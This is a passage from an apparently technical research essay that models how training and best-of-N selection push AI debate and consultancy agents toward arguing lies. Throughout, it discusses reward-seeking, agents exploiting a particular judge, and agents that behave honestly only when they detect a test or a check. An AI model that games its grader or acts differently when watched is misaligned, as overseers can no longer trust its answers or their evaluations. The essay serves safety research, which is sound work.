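and the log odds change at a constant rate, equal to the ASD. After training for a time $t$,

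$$\frac{q}{1-q} = \frac{q_0}{1-q_0}\,\exp(\text{ASD}\times t)$$

So β is now $1/t$. In our model, the agent argues the truth 88% of the time at $t = 1$, 55% at $t = 10$ and 14% at $t = 20$. The probability falls to 50% at about $t = 11$. The unit of time depends on the learning rate, so we can't convert $t$ into training steps without fitting the model to a real run.

With a fixed penalty, the model settles at some $q$. Without one, β keeps falling, and even a tiny advantage for the lie is eventually enough to make the model choose it. A protocol with a slightly negative ASD might therefore look harmless in a short training run but fail in a longer one.

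Ordinary policy gradients, the basic method for training a model on rewards, behave differently. They adjust the model's parameters in the direction that raises the expected score fastest. If the only parameter is the log odds, that gives

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{q}{1-q} = q(1-q)\,\text{ASD}$$

The extra factor $q(1-q)$ is 0.25 when $q$ is one half, 0.09 at 90% and about 0.01 at 99%. Learning slows down near certainty because the model hardly ever tries the other answer, and it can't learn much from an answer it doesn't try. The time our model takes to reach even odds then depends heavily on where it starts:

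| Truth argued before training | Time to even odds, replicator | Time to even odds, policy gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 11 | 66 |
| 99% | 23 | 541 |
| 99.9% | 35 | 5,064 |

The two columns use different units, but their proportional growth can be compared. Raising initial honesty from 90% to 99.9% roughly triples the time under the replicator equation and multiplies it by 76 under policy gradients. Honesty before training therefore offers more protection than the plain formula suggests, if the model is nearly always honest on the questions where lying is rewarded.

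It also means that one training run can produce different temperatures, depending on where the model started. At $t = 66$ under policy gradients, a model that started at 50% has fallen to 10%, which gives a β of 0.09. A model that started at 99% has fallen only to 98.8%, which gives a β of about 1.4. Both had the same training and the same reward for lying. Fitting β to questions where the starting model was undecided would greatly overstate how responsive the agent is on questions where it had a firm habit.

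Starting frequencies also matter when there are several possible lies. Suppose two lies earn the same reward, but the model uses one nine times as often. The replicator equation keeps this ratio constant, but policy gradients increase it, because the model produces the common lie more often and so training reinforces it more. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* calls effects of this kind "rich-get-richer dynamics".

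### Evidence from a large training run

Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) shows that such equations can be useful in practice. Reflection trained its language model Beam with a method that samples a group of answers to each prompt and rewards each one according to how far it exceeds the group's average, in standard deviations. For a behavior that appears in a share $q$ of answers, the report derives

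$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{q}{1-q} \approx 2c\,g\,q(1-q)$$

where $g$ is the behavior's advantage in standard deviations and $c$ is a constant for the training recipe. The factor $q(1-q)$ is the same as in the policy-gradient equation. Reflection estimated $q$ and $g$ from a few dozen groups before training began, and fitted $c$ once on a completed run.

The largest test used a related equation, in which the reward rises in proportion to the spread of rewards within each group. Across 318 runs, its predictions of how much each part of the reward would improve correlated at 0.79 with the actual gains. Predictions based only on the best reward that the starting model could reach in several attempts correlated at 0.46. In a smaller test, the equation for behaviors correctly predicted whether particular bad habits, such as needless formatting, would grow or shrink under different rewards. None of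 these tests involved arguing before a judge, but a developer could measure $q$ and $g$ for lying in the same way before training an agent to persuade.

If every truth earns one fixed score and every lie another, measuring advantages in standard deviations cancels out the size of the ASD, because the standard deviation within a group is proportional to the gap between the two scores. At $q = 0.9$, the lie scores 3.3 standard deviations above the truth whether it earns 0.2 more or 0.02 more. If the judge's scores also vary randomly, with a standard deviation of 0.3 for each side, the lie is 0.65 standard deviations ahead in the first case and only 0.07 in the second. With this training method, the judge's consistency therefore matters about as much as the ASD, and training with a very consistent judge can teach the agent to exploit a tiny reward for lying.

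A behavior also has to occur before training can reward it. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes this problem for a good behavior, declining to answer when unsure. The model rarely declined, so Reflection first trained it on examples in which about two thirds of the responses did. The same constraint limits lying. If a model argues the lie once in a thousand attempts and training uses groups of 16, fewer than 2% of groups contain a lie to compare with the truth, so on most prompts the model learns nothing about which side earns more reward.

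### β as best-of-N selection

A developer can also leave the model alone, sample $N$ arguments from it, and submit the one that the judge scores highest. This is *best-of-N* selection. If false arguments always score higher than true ones, our agent submits a true one only when all $N$ samples are true:

$$q = q_0^N$$

At $N = 8$ this is $0.9^8$, or 0.43. Seven samples are enough to bring $q$ just below one half. An agent that starts at 99% needs 69 samples, and one that starts at 99.9% needs 693.

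Raising $N$ has much the same effect as lowering β, except that the result doesn't depend on the size of the score gap. Best-of-8 gives 0.43 whether the lie scores 0.2 higher or 0.001 higher. Matching this with the penalty formula would require a β of 0.081 in the first case and 0.0004 in the second. Arcadia Alignment gives the general rule that the chance of best-of-N picking an answer from a pool of samples depends only on the answer's rank. A temperature estimated from best-of-N results at one ASD is therefore useless at another, at least when the scores of the two sides don't overlap.

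When they overlap, the size of the gap matters again, because it affects how often the best lie outranks the best truth. Suppose each argument's score contains independent Gumbel noise with scale 0.1, the kind of noise that produced the softmax rule earlier. If the lie is ahead by 0.2 on average, our agent argues the truth 67% of the time at $N = 8$, and this falls toward a limit of 55% as $N$ grows. Extra samples improve the best truth and the best lie by the same amount, so the limit is the same as in the penalty formula with $\beta = 0.1$. Here $\beta$ is the spread in argument quality and depends little on $N$. With normally distributed noise, which produces fewer extreme scores, the agent argues the lie almost every time once $N$ is large enough.

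Arcadia Alignment uses best-of-N as a substitute for training debaters because it takes less compute. Choosing the best of ten answers shifted the debater's win rate by over 20 percentage points, much more than a single step of reinforcement learning would, which is good evidence that the method applies real optimization pressure. But best-of-N can't show habits that carry over from one question to another, as Arcadia Alignment acknowledges. A trained agent might learn one trick that works on the judge for every question, while best-of-N has to find it by chance each time.

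### Training agents to debate and consult

After Kenton and colleagues published their 2024 results, Roger asked for an experiment that would test the model directly. Researchers would train a consultant to be as convincing as possible, let it choose its side, and see whether it learns to argue for answers it believes are wrong because they are easier to defend. Nobody seems to have run this exact experiment.

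Roger also suggested adding a small reward for bad answers, to check whether the agent is honest by luck or because honesty is well rewarded. The replicator formula shows why this would help. If the truth earns 0.01 more than a lie, a model that starts out arguing the truth 90% of the time will argue it more than 99.9% of the time by $t = 500$. With a bonus of 0.02 for lying, it would argue the truth only 6% of the time. If the truth earned 0.3 more, the bonus would make no visible difference.

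A version without training would sample eight arguments for each answer and submit the most convincing of the sixteen. Roger considered this somewhat unrealistic because it gives the agent nearly perfect knowledge of the judge. The method also ignores the starting model's honesty, since half the arguments defend the lie even if the model would rarely choose to. So although it is a good test of what the judge rewards, it predicts a particular model's behavior poorly.

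The self-play experiment gives evidence about how training changes the scores themselves. It trained a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters to argue about short stories that the judge couldn't read. The trained consultant persuaded the judge 50% of the time, up from 36%, but the judge became no more accurate. Accuracy in consultancy was 68% across the stages of training. If it was 68% at both the start and the end, the consultant's win rate rose from about 54% to 68% when it argued for the truth, and from about 18% to 32% when it argued for the lie.

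Whether consultancy training weakened the incentive to be honest depends on the scoring rule. If the agent earns 1 for winning and 0 for losing, the incentive did not change, because the average ASD stayed at 0.36. But the true answer won three times as often as the false one at the start and only about twice as often at the end, so an agent that compares its chances by their ratio would have less reason to be honest after training. Debate training strengthened the win-or-lose incentive, since the 4-point rise in judge accuracy mentioned earlier raises the ASD by 0.08.

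The way the agents argued fits this. Trained debaters quoted 96% more words from the stories than they had at first, while trained consultants quoted 70% fewer, although that decline was barely significant. In the consultants' second speeches, 98% of the quoted material had already appeared in their first. Debaters that did well with the training judge also did well with a different one (a correlation of 0.98), but for consultants the correlation was 0.51. So part of what consultants learned probably worked only on the judge they trained with, and an ASD measured with that judge may not hold for another.

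These changes complicate the idea of β as training time, which assumed fixed scores. If the ASD changes, the log odds depend on its total over training. Suppose it starts at +0.2 and falls by 0.02 per unit of time as the agent learns better lies, reaching zero at $t = 10$. At $t = 15$ the lie earns 0.1 more than the truth, yet an agent that started at 90% now argues the truth 95% of the time, because the earlier rewards for honesty still outweigh the later ones for lying. It doesn't fall below one half until about $t = 28$. An agent can therefore look more honest than it did before training even when the judge is already rewarding it for lies.

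Something like this may explain why accuracy peaked and then declined when Kenton, Janzer and colleagues trained a model without a critic. Once the model had learned to impersonate the judge, its wrong answers could score higher. But accuracy could also rise and then fall while the scores stayed fixed, if the model first improved on questions where the true answer scored well and then slowly got worse on the rest. We would need the ASD at several stages of training to tell these explanations apart.

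The evidence from training on human approval is weaker than it once looked. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2025) argued that training on human feedback can teach models to mislead people without anyone intending it. A critique on the ICLR conference's blog site, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, attributes much of the result to major bugs that made the training unrealistic and easy to exploit. The critique corrects one of the experiments and finds no support for the original claims, though it doesn't dispute that such training gives models an incentive to mislead.

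### Do models follow their grader more as training goes on?

If β falls during training, a model's choices should depend more and more on what it expects to score well. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested something close to this on saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from a single run of reinforcement learning without safety training. They trained two copies of each version on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader, the automated process that scores answers, rewards completing the task, while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other learned the reverse. Both copies then faced a task they could complete only by breaking a promise to be honest.

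The late version broke its promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards completion, and 9% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. The rates for an early version were 40% and 24%. The log odds of breaking the promise therefore differed by 4.2 between the two copies of the late version and by 0.75 between the two copies of the early one. In the softmax model, this difference is the change in the expected score gap divided by β. If the documents changed both versions' expectations by the same amount, β was about 5.6 times smaller in the late version. Each rate comes from roughly 300 samples, so sampling error alone gives that factor a range of about 3.5 to 9.

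That calculation is loose. The two copies also held opposite beliefs about what the leadership wants, so a model whose answers no longer depended on its leadership's wishes would show a similar change, even if its score had no more influence on those answers than before. Later versions might also absorb the documents more thoroughly. Højmark and colleagues have some evidence against the second explanation. Across 14 coding evaluations, the influence of the grader's preferences tended to grow during training, while comparisons between other authorities, such as users and developers, stayed flat or changed much less.

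Training the open model gpt-oss-120b specifically to cheat on tests raised its average shift toward the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

The trend may not be general. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, repeated the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. One positive and one negative result on different models don't settle much, but they suggest we shouldn't assume that reinforcement learning lowers β regardless of the amount. The kind of training probably matters as well.

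*Physics of RL* describes a toy model in which more diverse training makes reward-seeking reasoning more likely to take over, and enough diversity makes it dominate even if it is very rare at first. A plausible reason is that a habit of asking what the judge will accept earns reward on every topic, while a narrower habit earns reward only on its own topic. If so, an agent trained before many judges on many subjects could end up with a low β even on subjects it has never practiced.

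Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for quantifying which training pressures make a trait more or less common. The aim is to find what makes misaligned traits spread and to test arguments that have so far been mostly qualitative. For an arguing agent, the trait would be choosing the lie when it scores higher. We can't tell from the final $q$ alone whether the agent learned this from the judge's reward or from some other part of its training.

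### Agents that behave differently in use

This assumes that an agent responds to scores in use as it did in training. Højmark and colleagues note that a model might think about its grader on tasks that resemble its training but follow ordinary habits in conversation, so they treat reward-seeking as a property of a model on a given range of inputs. We should treat β the same way, because an agent's β can have one value in training and another, or none, in use.

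This is a problem for Roger's version of open consultancy, where people accept the trained agent's choice of side without consulting the judge. If the agent knows that no judge will score it, both answers earn the same and every question is a tie. The agent may keep a habit of honesty from training, but honesty no longer earns it a higher score.

Developers could have a judge check some answers at random. If the agent expects a check with probability $r$, the expected score difference is $r$ times the ASD, which has the same effect as dividing β by $r$. In our running example, where the ASD is 0.288 and $\beta = 0.1$, an agent that expects a check every time argues the truth 94.7% of the time. If it expects a check on a tenth of questions, the rate falls to 57%, unless developers multiply the scores on checked questions by ten.

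Tests have the opposite problem, because an agent may behave well when it notices that it is being tested. OpenAI reports that this awareness has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations. Suppose an agent argues the truth 98% of the time when it recognizes a test, and otherwise follows the score as our model does at $\beta = 0.05$, arguing the truth 14% of the time. If it recognizes nine tests in ten, it argues the truth in 90% of tests. This matches the model's rate before training, so we would conclude that training had changed nothing.

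Højmark and colleagues changed their models' beliefs by training them on documents, partly because a capable model that reads about a grader's preference in its prompt may guess that someone is testing it and do what it thinks the tester wants. The bonus experiment described earlier, in which an experimenter tells the agent that it will earn extra points for lying, has the same problem. If the agent turns down the bonus, it may be unwilling to lie for any bonus, or it may have worked out which answer the experimenter hoped to see.
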